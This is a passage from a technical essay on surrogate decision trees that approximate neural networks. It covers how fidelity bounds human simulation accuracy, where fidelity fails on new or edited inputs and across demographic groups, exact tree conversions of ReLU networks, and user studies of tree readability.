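If S is 1, both limits equal F. A participant who never misreads a tree with 90% fidelity agrees with the network on exactly 90% of the inputs, and better layout or training cannot raise that score while the participant keeps following the tree. *Explaining Black-Box Models through Counterfactuals* (2023) points out that even a surrogate with 99% fidelity is potentially misleading for one prediction in 100.

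To beat F, a person has to depart from the tree, and has to do so mostly where it is wrong. Let r be the share of the person's departures that fall on such inputs. With two answers,

G = F + (1 − S) × (2r − 1)

because each departure gains a correct prediction where the tree was wrong and loses one where it was right. The officer gains overall only if r is above one half. Fifteen departures made at random would hit 1.5 of the tree's 10 errors on average. The officer needs to hit at least 8 to come out ahead, and even then G only rises from 0.90 to 0.91.

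An officer could score above F by knowing something about the network that the tree leaves out. For example, an officer who has noticed that the network refuses applicants with missed payments can overrule the tree when it approves them. This knowledge might come from seeing the network's answers on earlier cases, or from ordinary experience of lending if the network is usually right about who repays. A score above F therefore shows that the participant had information from outside the tree, and the extra points should not be credited to the tree.

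Geirhos and colleagues measure this kind of overlap with Cohen's kappa, which rescales G so that independent errors score 0 and perfect agreement scores 1:

κ = (G − expected G) / (1 − expected G)

For the loan officer, expected G is 0.78. If the officer's actual G is 0.90, κ is 0.12/0.22, or about 0.55, which is far above chance. The officer would have caught three-quarters of the tree's errors but introduced as many new errors as they caught, so they would predict the network no better than someone who read the tree perfectly and caught none.

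The inequality also bounds S, the participants' agreement with the tree, when F and G are known. If F is 0.90 and G is 0.80, S can be anywhere from 0.70 to 0.90, so the participants may have read the tree badly or as well as they could. Agreement with the tree is therefore worth reporting even when the experimenter has fixed F. Bin Rawshan and colleagues chose test items on which the tree and the network agreed 90% of the time, but they left out the participants' agreement with the tree, wrongly calling it "redundant".

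### The inputs and the baseline behind a fidelity figure

S alone gives no information about the network. If participants match the tree 85% of the time and F is unknown, G could be anything from 0 to 1. An experimenter could hand out a tree extracted from a different bank's network and get the same S, because participants answer from the tree and never see the network.

The value of F reported in the paper that introduced the tree may not apply to the experiment, because the test items may come from a different distribution. Suppose the bank's network refuses 90% of applicants, and the tree agrees with every refusal but only half of the approvals. The tree disagrees with the network on 5% of applicants, so its published fidelity is 95%. An experimenter then picks equal numbers of approvals and refusals, as researchers often do to stop participants from scoring well by always giving the same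 answer. The tree still disagrees with half of the approvals, but these now make up a quarter of the test. With the same tree and network, fidelity drops to 75%, and so does the score of a reader who follows the tree perfectly.

Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, explains that overall disagreement is an average of the disagreement in each region of inputs, weighted by the share of test inputs in that region. Burger trained a small network on an artificial two-feature problem and picked 50 points where it was almost evenly split between two answers. Around each point, Burger fitted a logistic regression to copy the network. The mean squared difference between the two models' probabilities was 0.0536 over whole neighbourhoods, but 0.1094 within a distance of 0.3 from the point the surrogate was meant to explain. Burger's sampling method puts only about 4% of inputs that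 close, so poor agreement there hardly affects the average. These surrogates were regressions, but the same averaging applies to trees.

A surrogate's fidelity can be higher or lower on test data than on inputs drawn uniformly. *Model Reconstruction Using Counterfactual Explanations* (2024) reports one set of surrogate networks for a credit data set with an average fidelity of 77% on test data and 90% on uniform inputs, and another set with 82% and 78%. An experimenter can measure fidelity on the items in a study by running the tree and the network on each one and counting the matches, which takes seconds.

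The resulting figure still needs a baseline. If the network refuses 90% of the tested applicants, a "tree" with a single leaf that says "refuse" has a fidelity of 90%, and everyone who reads it will predict the network correctly 90% of the time. They will have learned which answer is more common and nothing about how the network tells applicants apart. Burger proposes a score that makes the comparison explicit. For models that output plain answers, with M as the share of inputs that get the network's most common answer, it becomes

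skill = 1 − (1 − F) / (1 − M)

A fidelity of 0.90 gives a skill of 0.8 if the network splits its answers evenly, 0 if it gives one answer 90% of the time, and −1 if it gives one answer 95% of the time. Burger's experiment measured skill against the network's average probability in the neighbourhood. The surrogates' mean skill was 0.742 over whole neighbourhoods and 0.258 close to the points they were meant to explain.

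In the diabetes data that Bastani and colleagues used, only 11.8% of patients had the disease, so a model that always answers "low risk" would match the true labels for 88.2% of them. The F1 scores that Bastani and colleagues used avoid this problem, because a model that never answers "high risk" scores zero if that is the positive class. But an F1 score is not a share of matching answers, so it cannot replace F in the inequality.

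Participants' scores should also be compared with the score they would get by always giving the same answer. *More Accurate, Less Human* (2026) tested vision models on questions with three options, where random guessing scores a third. On one task, always picking the same position scored 39%, and several small models did roughly that. Similarly, if a network refuses 88% of loan applicants, a loan officer can match it 88% of the time by predicting refusal for everyone.

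### How few test items widen the range

Simulation studies often use a few dozen items at most, because people get tired. Suppose an experimenter draws 20 applications at random from a population where F is 0.90. On average the tree and the network will differ on two of them, but there is about a 12% chance that they differ on none and a 13% chance that they differ on four or more. A perfect reader would score 100% in the first case and 80% or less in the second. The experimenter can remove this uncertainty for the test by measuring F on the 20 items, but it remains for the next 20 applications.

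Recruiting more people doesn't help with that either, because a thousand participants who answer the same 20 questions only show precisely how people do on those 20 questions. To account for this, *More Accurate, Less Human* treats the images as the random sample and repeatedly redraws them to see how much each score moves. On a task with 80 silhouettes, the 95% interval extended up to 11 percentage points either side of the score. Such intervals shrink with the square root of the number of items, so a test with 20 items would give about 22 points either side in the worst case, which is wider than the whole range from 0.75 to 0.95 in the loan example.

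Bastani and colleagues expected that high fidelity would "intuitively" make answers read from the tree true of the black box as well, and they checked this using questions from their user study. For the diabetes tree, all four of the answers they checked matched. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because even if only 70% of such answers matched in general, all four would match about a quarter of the time.

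The shortage is worst where it matters most. Whether participants know anything about the network beyond what the tree says depends on the inputs where the two models differ, and a random test of 20 items has about two of those. An experimenter can include more of them on purpose, say ten of each kind, and then weight the results back to the original mix:

G = F × (score where the models agree) + (1 − F) × (score where they differ)

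Suppose a test has ten items where the tree agrees with the network and ten where it doesn't. If participants match the network on 90% of the first group and 30% of the second, their raw score is 60%. With fidelity (F) at 0.90, their weighted score is 0.81 + 0.03 = 0.84, which describes how they would do on ordinary applicants. The 30% is also more reliable than it would be in a random sample of 20 applicants, which would include only about two disagreements.

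### Counterfactual tasks

These limits assume that F, S and G are measured on the same inputs. In counterfactual simulation the participant creates new inputs, and fidelity on the original inputs may be a very poor guide to fidelity on the new ones.

Suppose a network has one input, x, spread evenly between 0 and 10, and approves when x is above 5.0. The surrogate tree has a single test and approves when x is above 5.1. They disagree only between 5.0 and 5.1, which is 1% of inputs, so fidelity is 99%. A participant reads the tree perfectly and tries to change the network's output by making the smallest edit that changes the tree's output. The participant raises x to 5.11 if it is below 5.1 and lowers it to 5.09 if it is above 5.1.

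Raising x works for every input below 5.0, because the network switches from refusing to approving. It doesn't work for the few inputs between 5.0 and 5.1, which the network already approved. Lowering x never works, because the network still approves at 5.09. The participant therefore succeeds on 50% of inputs. If the experimenter had asked only for edits that turn approvals into refusals, a participant who read the tree perfectly would have failed nearly every time, even though the tree has 99% fidelity.

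Higher fidelity does not prevent a participant's edits from failing on the network. With the tree's threshold at 5.001, fidelity is 99.99%, but edits that stop less than 0.001 past the threshold still fail half of the time. Such failures are possible at any fidelity below 100%. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) warns that there is "no guarantee" that a counterfactual worked out on a surrogate holds on the original model.

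The triangle inequality still holds, but it needs a second fidelity, F′, measured on the edited inputs. Suppose every edit changes the tree's answer and there are only two answers. The network's output then changes if the tree matches it both before and after the edit, or at neither point. By the same reasoning as before, the success rate lies between |F + F′ − 1| and 1 − |F − F′|. In the example, the 51% of inputs below 5.1 move to 5.11, where both models approve, and the other 49% move to 5.09, in the gap where only the network approves. That gap held only 1% of the inputs before the edits. F′ is therefore 0.51, and the limits are 0.50 and 0.52.

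A larger edit would help here, because the network refuses if x is lowered to 4.99 instead of 5.09. In the simulations of Bin Rawshan and colleagues, success also rose when the simulated participants went further past the boundary, which the paper explains by differences between the surrogates' boundaries and the network's. But in their preliminary study with students, they asked for the attribute to change "as little as possible", which steers people towards the inputs where those differences matter. F doesn't show how much further to go, because it depends on how many inputs lie between the two thresholds, however far apart the thresholds are. If very few applicants had values between 5 and 7, a tree with a threshold of 7 could also have 99% fidelity, and the participant would have to overshoot the tree's threshold by 2.

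White and d'Avila Garcez (2019), in *Measurable Counterfactual Local Explanations for Any Classifier*, measure the distance directly. For each feature, their program changes the input in small steps until the model's answer flips. The difference between that change and the one the surrogate predicts is called the counterfactual fidelity error. In one example, a network gives a patient a 72% probability of diabetes. On a standardised scale, the patient's glucose was 0.24 and had to fall to −1.08 to flip the answer, but the surrogate, a regression, predicted the flip at −0.72. The changes it predicted for body mass index and age were also too small, so making the predicted change to any one of the three features would not have flipped the network's answer. In the threshold example, this error is 0.1 for nearly every input, and it would be 2 for the tree with a threshold of 7, even though F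 is the same.

*Unifying VXAI* (2025) catalogues a simpler check for rules and trees, which is to change an input so that it breaks the rule's conditions, run the black box, and see whether its output changes. It also lists a measure that compares a surrogate's agreement with the black box before and after small changes to the inputs, which amounts to comparing F with F′.

Hase and Bansal's version of the task, where the experimenter makes the edits, is easier to analyse because it is forward simulation on edited inputs. The original limits apply as long as the fidelity F is measured on those inputs.

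### Inputs unlike those that F was measured on

An edit is an extreme way to change the distribution of inputs, but the distribution can also change when a different group of people starts applying for loans. The tree and the network disagree on a fixed set of inputs, and F is 1 minus the probability that an input falls in that set. Mohri's lecture slides *Adaptation Theory and Algorithms* show that when the distribution changes, the rate of disagreement changes by exactly as much as the probability of that set. With thresholds at 5.0 and 5.1, fidelity falls from 99% to 70% if 30% of the new applicants have values in between, and rises to 100% if none do.

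Even if nobody can examine the new inputs, fidelity cannot fall by more than the largest difference between the probabilities that the old and new distributions give to any possible group of inputs. If no group's share of applicants has changed by more than 5 percentage points, a tree with 99% fidelity still has at least 94%. However, Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, note that it is impossible to estimate this difference accurately from a limited sample when the distributions could be anything.

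"A theory of learning from different domains" replaces the variation distance between old and new inputs with a smaller quantity, based only on the sets of inputs on which two models from a chosen family can disagree. For simple families, a program can estimate this quantity from unlabeled samples of old and new inputs. The result applies to a surrogate only if the family includes both the tree and the network. Models from a family big enough to include a large network can probably disagree on almost any set of inputs, so the guarantee is likely to be weak where people most want a surrogate.

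The tree doesn't show where it may stop matching the network. A leaf reached by "income above $40,000" gives the same answer for an income of $45,000 and one of $4 million, even if nobody in the data earned over $200,000, while the network's output may change several times in between. *Faithful to What?* (Eshbaugh, 2025) reports that, even on familiar data, some surrogates with high fidelity missed the gains in accuracy that set the network apart from simpler models.

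The bank can measure fidelity more easily than it can bound it. If it starts lending to students, it can run the network and the tree on the first thousand student applications and count the matches, without waiting years to see who repays. It may also need to measure S again, because students may follow branches of the tree that earlier applicants rarely reached, and the officers may be worse at reading those branches. Only another test with people would show whether they are.

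## Measured gaps between surrogates and the models they copy

Researchers can compare a surrogate with its network without recruiting participants, so they can measure much more than how often the outputs match overall. They have found high-fidelity surrogates that predict the true outcome worse than a simple regression does, and trees that copy a network much less accurately for one group of people than for others. Several of these studies used formulas or language models as surrogates, so not all of their results apply to trees.

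### Losing the network's advantage

Eshbaugh trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula (a weighted sum of the features) to the network's predictions. The formula copied the network well, with an R² of 0.92. R² is 1 when one set of numbers predicts another perfectly and 0 when it does no better than guessing the average. The network scored 0.87 against the true costs and an ordinary linear regression scored 0.78, but the surrogate formula scored only 0.67.

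The surrogate could not keep the network's lead over linear regression because it is a linear formula, and it can't predict costs better than the best linear formula, however closely it follows the network. Trees have the same limit. If the best possible tree of depth three predicts loan repayments with 80% accuracy, a depth-three surrogate cannot exceed 80%, even if the network it copies is 90% accurate. TREPAN's trees could beat C4.5's because C4.5 does not find the best tree.

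It is harder to explain why the surrogate did worse than the ordinary regression. If Eshbaugh fitted both formulas by least squares to the same cases, the 0.11 difference between their scores would be the part of the network's error that a linear correction could remove. The network's whole error is only 0.13, so this correction would raise its R² to 0.98. That seems implausible for insurance costs, and some of the shortfall may come from the fitting or the choice of test cases. Either way, the formula matches the network's predictions well but is a poor guide to what insurance costs depend on.

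LunarLander, the moon-landing game described earlier, is a similar case. The tree that Qian and colleagues extracted agreed with the network on 78.0% of states but earned only 45.6% of its reward, while a logistic regression with lower fidelity earned nearly twice the network's reward. Fidelity is measured on the states the network reaches in its own flights, whereas reward depends on the states the surrogate reaches. The network, trained with a method called DQN, was also a poor model to copy, since a logistic regression could outscore it.

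For a network trained with a second method, PPO, the surrogate tree earned 81.8% of the network's reward in LunarLander. In the video game RoadRunner, the trees for the DQN and PPO networks earned 98.9% and 102.7% of the networks' rewards. Two networks trained with a third method always chose the same action, so single-leaf trees copied them perfectly, but this match is uninformative.

Qian and colleagues drew their trees only to depth three, but the fidelity and reward figures are for the full trees. Someone who uses the drawing to predict the LunarLander network's actions may therefore be right on fewer than 78.0% of states, even if they read the drawing correctly.

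### Agreement on answers and agreement on edits

A surrogate can match a model's outputs and still react differently when the input changes. In *Surrogate Fidelity*, Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues (2026) measured this with eleven language models, using each as a surrogate for the others, so none of the surrogates was a tree. For each yes-or-no question about a short passage, the researchers recorded how strongly a model preferred one answer to the other. They then removed one sentence at a time and called the change in preference that sentence's attribution.

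For the median pair of models, preferences on the full questions agreed with an R² of 0.718, but attributions, measured by removing sentences, agreed with an R² of only 0.451. Removing single words instead lowered the attribution R² to 0.168. These attribution scores bear on counterfactual simulation because removing text is an edit. Someone who used one model to predict how another would respond to an edit would do much worse than the agreement on full questions suggests.

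Part of the gap comes from the true labels. Two models that usually answer correctly will both lean towards "yes" when the true answer is yes and "no" when it is no, which raises their agreement in predictions even if they have little else in common. Among questions whose true answer was yes, median agreement was 0.498 for predictions and 0.428 for attributions. Among the "no" questions, attributions agreed slightly more than predictions. On the questions that both models got right, attributions agreed far more than predictions, at 0.559 against 0.214 for "yes" questions. So agreement in predictions does not imply agreement in attributions, and neither is always higher.

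Agreement also varied widely between questions, which the average doesn't show. Chlenski and colleagues used a small open model, Qwen 2.5-14B, to guess which sentence of a passage most influenced GPT-4o. Qwen was right 82% of the time on the third of questions where one sentence strongly supported its own answer, and 47% of the time on the rest. A surrogate tree could be tested the same way, by changing one feature and comparing how the tree's and the network's outputs change.

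### Which models are hardest to copy

Liu and Yang (2026), in *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, compared four kinds of model trained on the records of stroke patients. A language model, GPT-6 Astra, had to write a formula that reproduced each model's outputs, and it could query the model but not see inside it. An analyst's shorter formula served as a comparison. In the table, AUC measures how well the original models predicted death or dependency, and R² measures how closely the formulas matched the models.

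| Model | AUC | R² of the language model's formulas | R² of the analyst's formulas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.794 | 0.995 | 0.988 |
| Explainable boosting machine (mainly a sum of one curve per feature) | 0.794 | 0.990 | 0.973 |
| Gradient-boosted trees | 0.792 | 0.977 | 0.948 |
| Neural network | 0.791 | 0.941 | 0.925 |

Both kinds of formula were least accurate at copying the neural networks, even though the networks had at most two hidden layers of 32 units. The language model's formulas missed the networks' log-odds by 0.269 on average, enough to turn a predicted risk of 50% into 57%. Wu and colleagues expected a network to differ from its tree where the extra complexity improves its predictions, but here the complexity made the networks harder to copy, and they were no more accurate than the logistic regressions.

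The ranking may partly reflect the kind of surrogate. These formulas add up separate effects and some products of two features, much as logistic regressions and boosting machines do. A tree might copy the boosted trees more easily. The language model's formulas had a median of 128 terms and the analyst's had 42, so a person could check either with a calculator but could hardly simulate it in their head.

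### Fidelity for different groups

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, fitted shallow trees to neural networks on four data sets and measured fidelity, or how often the tree matched the network, separately by sex or race. On three data sets, the group with the lowest fidelity was about 1 percentage point below the average. On the fourth, where the networks predicted which law students would pass the bar exam, one racial group was 11.5 points below. For trees fitted to a logistic regression on the bar exam data, the largest shortfall was 3.7 points.

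Balagopalan and colleagues balanced the groups in the training data by repeating examples, but the gaps did not reliably shrink. The group with the worst fidelity was not always the smallest. *Fairness via Explanation Quality* (2022) also found that differences between groups were more likely when the original model was complex and non-linear. *Understanding Disparities in Post Hoc Machine Learning Explanation* (2024) later adopted Balagopalan and colleagues' measures.

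A tree can have equal fidelity for men and women and still misrepresent the network's fairness. Suppose the bank's network approves 60% of men and 60% of women, and the tree agrees with it on 90% of each group. If the tree approves every man and refuses every woman on whom the two disagree, it approves 70% of men and 50% of women. Anyone reading the tree would conclude that the network favours men by 20 percentage points, when it approves both groups at the same rate.

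Balagopalan and colleagues prove the general rule. Count an approval as 1 and a refusal as 0, and let the gap be the approval rate of men minus that of women. Then

gap(t) − gap(f) = average of t(x) − f(x) among men − average of t(x) − f(x) among women

In the example this is 0.10 − (−0.10) = 0.20. Fidelity measures only the number of disagreements, but their direction also matters.

### Fidelity on unfamiliar inputs

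In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023) tested whether simplified networks still match the originals on new kinds of input. They trained small language models on strings of brackets, where the task is to name the closing bracket that matches an earlier opening one. They then simplified the part of each model that locates the opening bracket, reducing its vectors from 32 dimensions to as few as four. On strings with familiar bracket patterns, the simplified and original models almost always made the same prediction. On new patterns, the originals were still nearly always right, but the simplified models often gave different answers, so judging the originals by these copies would underestimate their accuracy.

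Another simplification limited the model to looking back at only one bracket. This worked on new patterns, but on strings nested more deeply than any in training, the simplified model did slightly better than the original. A copy can therefore make a network look worse or better than it is. Friedman and colleagues also found gaps when models trained on Java had to complete programs in other languages. Their simplified models were not trees, but the four dimensions came from training examples, much as a tree's thresholds do in CART.

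The more trustworthy model can also change while fidelity stays stable. Eshbaugh trained a network on house prices in the middle 80% of California areas by income, then tested it on the richest and poorest tenths. The surrogate's fidelity was about 0.65 in both the middle-income and the richest areas. But it predicted true prices clearly less accurately than the network in the middle-income areas and more accurately in the richest. In the poorest tenth, fidelity fell to 0.289.

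More recent results are slightly more encouraging about predicting behavior on new inputs. *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?* (2025) reports that, across 270 models trained on bracket strings, internal patterns on familiar strings helped predict which rule a model would follow on unfamiliar ones. A tree fitted only to a network's outputs cannot use those patterns. *Position* (2026) recommends testing an explanation on inputs where the proposed mechanism still works but competing shortcuts fail. The bank's tree relies on income, debt and savings, so good test cases would be applicants who look safe on all three but have missed payments.

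### Whether an imperfect surrogate can explain anything

Rudin objects that if fidelity is below 100%, the tree and the network give different answers on at least one input, and the tree's explanation of that decision is wrong. Balagopalan and colleagues add that these errors may fall mostly on one group. A bank can catch them by running both models on each applicant and withholding the explanation when they disagree. This check misses cases where the tree reaches the network's answer in a different way, as in Rudin's example of a surrogate that tests for race.

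Fidelity of 95% means that the surrogate tree and the neural network agree on 95% of cases. It doesn't show whether missed payments or low income led to a particular refusal, which is a serious problem for an applicant who wants to know why. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) argues that when an explanation has legal consequences, a convincing but unfaithful one may be the worst case.

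The reply to Rudin is that many questions concern more than one decision, and an approximation with known error can answer some of them. Suppose a regulator has the bank's tree and knows its fidelity in each group, but cannot run the network. The tree approves 75% of men and 45% of women, and its fidelity is 95% in both groups. The network's approval rates can each differ from the tree's by at most 5 points, so the network approves at least 70% of men and at most 50% of women. The regulator therefore knows that the gap is at least 20 points, without knowing how the network decides any individual case.

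A tree can also group a network's outputs without replacing them. *ShapShift* (2026) uses trees in this way to explain why a network's average prediction changes from one population to another. Suppose a tree has two leaves, and last year half the applicants fell in each. The network's average approval probability was 0.8 in the first leaf and 0.4 in the second, or 0.6 overall. This year 70% of applicants fall in the first leaf, and the average in each leaf has risen by 0.02, so the overall average is 0.70. The shift between leaves accounts for 0.08 of the increase, and the tree leaves the other 0.02 unexplained. The averages all come from the network, so the tree's predictions cannot distort them.

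Error is more useful when reported for each leaf. *ReasonX* (2026) labels each leaf with the estimated probability that the black box gives the same answer there. A tree with 90% fidelity overall might have one leaf that holds 80% of applicants and has 99% fidelity, and another that holds the remaining 20% and has 54% fidelity. An officer who sees these figures knows to rely on the first leaf and ignore the second. In a tree that Qian and colleagues drew for Ms. Pac-Man, one leaf held 76,141 training states, and the network took the leaf's action in 99.7% of them.

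An imperfect surrogate can also be useful for finding faults. Liu and Yang planted a flaw in each of 24 clinical models, and GPT-6 Astra found it in 69 of 72 attempts. This is weaker support for surrogates than it may seem, because the language model found the flaws by querying the models, not by reading its own formulas. It also reported many other problems. About 15% of all the reports that Liu and Yang could check described problems they did not find in the models. These problems may occur only for one particular patient profile or not at all. A suspicious branch in a surrogate tree is likewise worth testing on the network before anyone acts on it.

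Rudin's objection therefore holds for explanations of single decisions. The reply works for questions whose answers change little when some of the outputs are wrong, provided the surrogate was chosen honestly. Someone who wants to hide a model's unfairness can look for a surrogate that makes the model appear fair.

### Trees that equal the network exactly

A tree can copy some networks with perfect fidelity. Many networks are built from ReLU units, which output their weighted sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise, so each unit is either on or off. For any given set of on units, the network reduces to a single weighted sum of the inputs. A tree can therefore test the units one by one and store the matching sum in each leaf. *Unwrapping All ReLU Networks* (2023) proves that every ReLU network whose data flow only forward from layer to layer has a tree that gives the same output on every input.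 The construction does not work for units with smooth curves, such as those in Liu and Yang's networks.

Such a tree needs tests that combine several features. One such test captures the slanted border from the earlier example, x₂ < 2x₁ − 0.5, whereas fifteen single-feature tests reached 98.4% fidelity. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a tiny network into an exact tree with three leaves.

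The tree can be very large because each additional unit can double the number of leaves. *Oblique Decision Trees from Derivatives of ReLU Networks* (Lee and Jaakkola, 2019) describes networks in which M units encode a tree with 2^M leaves, or about 1.1 trillion leaves for forty units. Some combinations of on and off units may be impossible. With two inputs, for example, forty units in one layer correspond to forty lines on a plane, which divide it into at most 821 regions. With 64 inputs, however, all 1.1 trillion combinations can occur.

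Extra layers multiply the number of regions. A network with two inputs and three layers of eight units can have more than 9,000, according to a formula in *Uncertainty Quantification for Sparse Deep Learning* (2020). The same growth affects methods for building exact trees, including those in *Towards Interpretable ANNs* (2020) and *Efficiently Transforming Neural Networks into Decision Trees* (2025).

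An exact tree doesn't save much work for someone with pencil and paper either. Running Craven and Shavlik's largest network, with 64 inputs and forty units, took 2,600 multiplications. If its units were ReLUs, a path through the exact tree could have forty tests, each a weighted sum of 64 features. Those tests would take 2,560 multiplications and the formula in the leaf another 64, so following the tree to one answer would take slightly longer than running the network. The tree's fidelity would be 100%, so a reader who made no mistakes would always predict the network correctly, but each prediction would take seven hours of arithmetic.

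A much smaller exact tree might exist, but finding the smallest one is hard even when the original model consists of trees. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm by Vidal and Schiffer, called "born-again trees" like Breiman and Shang's earlier method, that turns a random forest into the smallest single tree with identical outputs. Checking whether two single trees always give the same output is easy. A program takes every pair of leaves with different answers, one from each tree, and looks for an input that reaches both. Two trees with 16 leaves each have at most 256 such pairs, but a forest of 100 trees that size has up to 16^100 combinations of leaves. Vidal and Schiffer proved that even deciding whether one tree equals a given forest is NP-hard, so no known method can do it quickly in every case. Their proof does not settle the question for neural networks.

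Vidal and Ferry also describe a compromise that requires exact equality only for plausible inputs, such as those in regions that contain data. The bank could ask for a tree that matches its model on every applicant with an income below $200,000. Officers could rely on the tree for those applicants and would have to run the model for everyone else.

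## Experiments that score answers against the tree

S is how often participants' answers match the tree's output, so it measures only how well they read the tree. In one large experiment, people recruited online gave a tree's output correctly about three times in four. A smaller, better-educated group was right about nine times in ten, but far fewer of them could say how to change a tree's answer.

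### Following one case through a tree

For *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (2019), Slack, Friedler and colleagues recruited 1,000 people online and gave each a decision tree, a logistic regression and a small neural network, in random order. Each input was a set of numbers labelled a, b and so on, and participants had to work out whether the model's output would be yes or no. For the regressions and networks, a worksheet took them through the arithmetic one multiplication at a time. The experimenters then changed one of the numbers and asked for the new output. This is the easier version of counterfactual simulation, in which the experimenter makes the edit.

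Slack and colleagues trained the models on artificial data, so nobody could answer from knowledge of the subject. They also chose the inputs so that guessing, or assuming that the change had made no difference, would score 50% on both questions. They analysed the answers of the 930 people who passed an arithmetic check and said they had tried their best.

| Model | Correct on the first input | Correct after the change | Correct on both |
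|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 717 (77%) | 719 (77%) | 594 (64%) |
| Logistic regression | 592 (64%) | 579 (62%) | 425 (46%) |
| Neural network | 556 (60%) | 499 (54%) | 337 (36%) |

People did clearly better with the trees than with either of the other models. The networks were tiny. The paper's example network takes 18 multiplications, compared with 2,600 for Craven and Shavlik's largest. Even so, some people spent more than half an hour on a network, and their answers after the change were statistically no better than guesses.

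The 77% for trees is less impressive than it sounds, because guessing scores 50%. If everyone either followed the tree correctly or guessed, about 54% followed it, since 54% plus half of the remaining 46% is 77%. If the same people also followed it the second time, about 66% of participants should have got both answers right, which is close to the actual 64%. The errors may therefore come mostly from people who could not use the diagram at all, and a short lesson might have helped them.

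In *Using ontologies to enhance human understandability of global post-hoc explanations*, Confalonieri, Weyde and colleagues (2021) began with a short video lesson on decision trees. Their trees came from two neural networks, one for loan applications and one for heart disease. The networks each had a single hidden layer. The 63 participants were students, friends and acquaintances of the researchers; 28 had a PhD, and 47 were already somewhat familiar with decision trees.

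Each participant saw six trees extracted from one of the two networks, three by TREPAN and three by TREPAN Reloaded, a version modified to favor tests on general concepts. In the first task, participants read a full description of a case and gave the tree's answer. They were right 87% of the time with the TREPAN trees and 94% with the TREPAN Reloaded trees. The video probably contributed to these higher scores, but the participants' education and the use of meaningful features such as income may have as well.

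Qian and colleagues tested 50 people on a tree that copies a network playing Ms. Pac-Man, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the tree's action. The tree's inputs are sixteen numbers that a feature extractor computes from the screen, and they acknowledge that these numbers have no explicit meaning. None of them has a label such as "distance to the nearest ghost", so knowing to avoid ghosts doesn't help someone follow the tree. The task can therefore only test whether people can compare numbers with thresholds.

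The four questions do not seem to fit the printed tree. In the paper's worked example, the tree compares feature 13 with 0.81, then feature 7 with 1.97, then feature 11 with 20.08. The questions give values only for features 2, 4 and 12, and most of these are in the thousands, such as 15,111.683. Readers therefore cannot carry out the first test, which uses feature 13.

Even if the missing features are assumed to be zero, the values in the questions are far too large. Qian and colleagues also fitted a linear regression to the same network, and its output should be close to an action's number, from 0 to 8. With the first question's values and zero for every other feature, the output is about −9,967. The questions may come from an earlier version of the features or the tree. Whatever the reason, the participants' answers are poor evidence of whether people can read the tree in the paper.

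### Questions about the whole tree

Working out whether education can ever affect a woman's loan application means checking every branch of the tree that a woman could reach, rather than following a single path as for one applicant. Confalonieri and colleagues tested this kind of question by asking participants to judge statements true or false, such as the statement that they were male and their education affected their eligibility. Participants were right 78% of the time with the TREPAN trees and 90% with the modified ones. Both scores were lower than for single cases, and the difference between the two tasks was statistically significant (p = 0.003).

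Bastani and colleagues asked similar questions of 46 graduate students with a background in machine learning. The students read a tree with 31 nodes (15 tests and 16 leaves) and a rule list for the same diabetes model. A rule list is a series of conditions checked in order, and the first that applies gives the answer. This one had eight conditions and a default answer for anyone who met none of them.

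Students got five questions about each. One asked whether otherwise healthy patients over a certain age were at high risk, and another asked which patients a stop-smoking programme should target. The instructions told students to ignore what they knew about diabetes and to skip any question they could not answer in about two minutes.

The students answered more accurately with the tree, even though it was much larger than the list (p = 0.02). Bastani and colleagues single out a question about which further facts the model would need before it could assess a group of patients. For the rule list, the patients were between 41 and 52 and took a medicine for arthritis. The list begins:

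- If the patient is under 41, low risk.
- Otherwise, if the patient takes the painkiller tramadol, high risk.
- Otherwise, if the patient takes the arthritis medicine, low risk.

The first rule does not apply to these patients, and the third covers everyone the second does not, so the rest of the list is irrelevant. The only missing fact is whether they take tramadol. Of the 46 students, 65% recognized this, while 91% answered the corresponding question about the tree correctly, a difference of about twelve people.

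A likely reason is that a tree puts irrelevant tests on other branches, while a list keeps them in the same column as the relevant ones. But the researchers had to fit the patients and the possible answers to each model, so the two questions also differed in other ways. The tree question was about patients over 50 with high cholesterol and a clear medical examination before surgery, and some of the gap may be due to it being easier.

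In the second half of the study, the same students read a 15-node tree and a decision set, which here worked like a rule list. Both described a controller for cart-pole, a pole-balancing task. In one question, students had to give the action for a particular state. In the other two, they had to decide whether the model had certain symmetries, such as whether its action was independent of the cart's position. A reader can largely answer the question about position by checking whether the model contains a test on it. Students did at least as well with the tree as with the decision set, but the difference was not significant.

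### Changing the tree's answer

Confalonieri and colleagues also tested whether people could use a tree to work out how to get a different result. One question described a man with three children whom the tree had refused a loan, and asked whether he could do anything to become eligible. Participants answered in their own words. With the TREPAN trees, they were right 49% of the time and took an average of 117 seconds. With the modified trees, they were right 67% of the time and took an average of 58 seconds.

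These scores look much worse than the 77% that Slack and colleagues found after changing an input themselves, partly because yes-or-no questions are easier to guess. Someone with no idea can get a yes-or-no question right half the time, but is unlikely to guess a suitable action. Correcting the 77% for lucky guesses in the same way as before gives about 54%, not far above 49%.

After the same correction, finding an action is still the hardest of the three tasks for the participants in the loan and heart study. With the TREPAN trees, their corrected scores would be 74% for single cases, 56% for true-or-false statements, and 49% for finding an action. The lower score makes sense because finding an action combines the other two tasks. The reader has to find the applicant's current leaf, look for a leaf with the other answer, and work out which tests lead there. Some of those tests may concern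 things the applicant cannot change.

The advantage of the modified trees was less consistent here than in the other tasks. Confalonieri and colleagues found that these trees led to more correct answers for loans, but did not report the same for heart disease. The two kinds of tree also used different features, so the actions that would work could differ between them.

An answer counted as correct if it would change the tree's output. The experimenters did not report running the networks on the changed applicants. As the earlier example with thresholds at 5.0 and 5.1 showed, a change that only just flips the tree's output can leave the network's unchanged, so an applicant who followed a "correct" answer might still not get the loan.

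### What the scores say about the original models

Slack and colleagues tested people on a tree that was the original model rather than a surrogate, so agreement with the tree was also agreement with the original. The models were 100% accurate on their test data, so scoring against the true labels would have given the same results.

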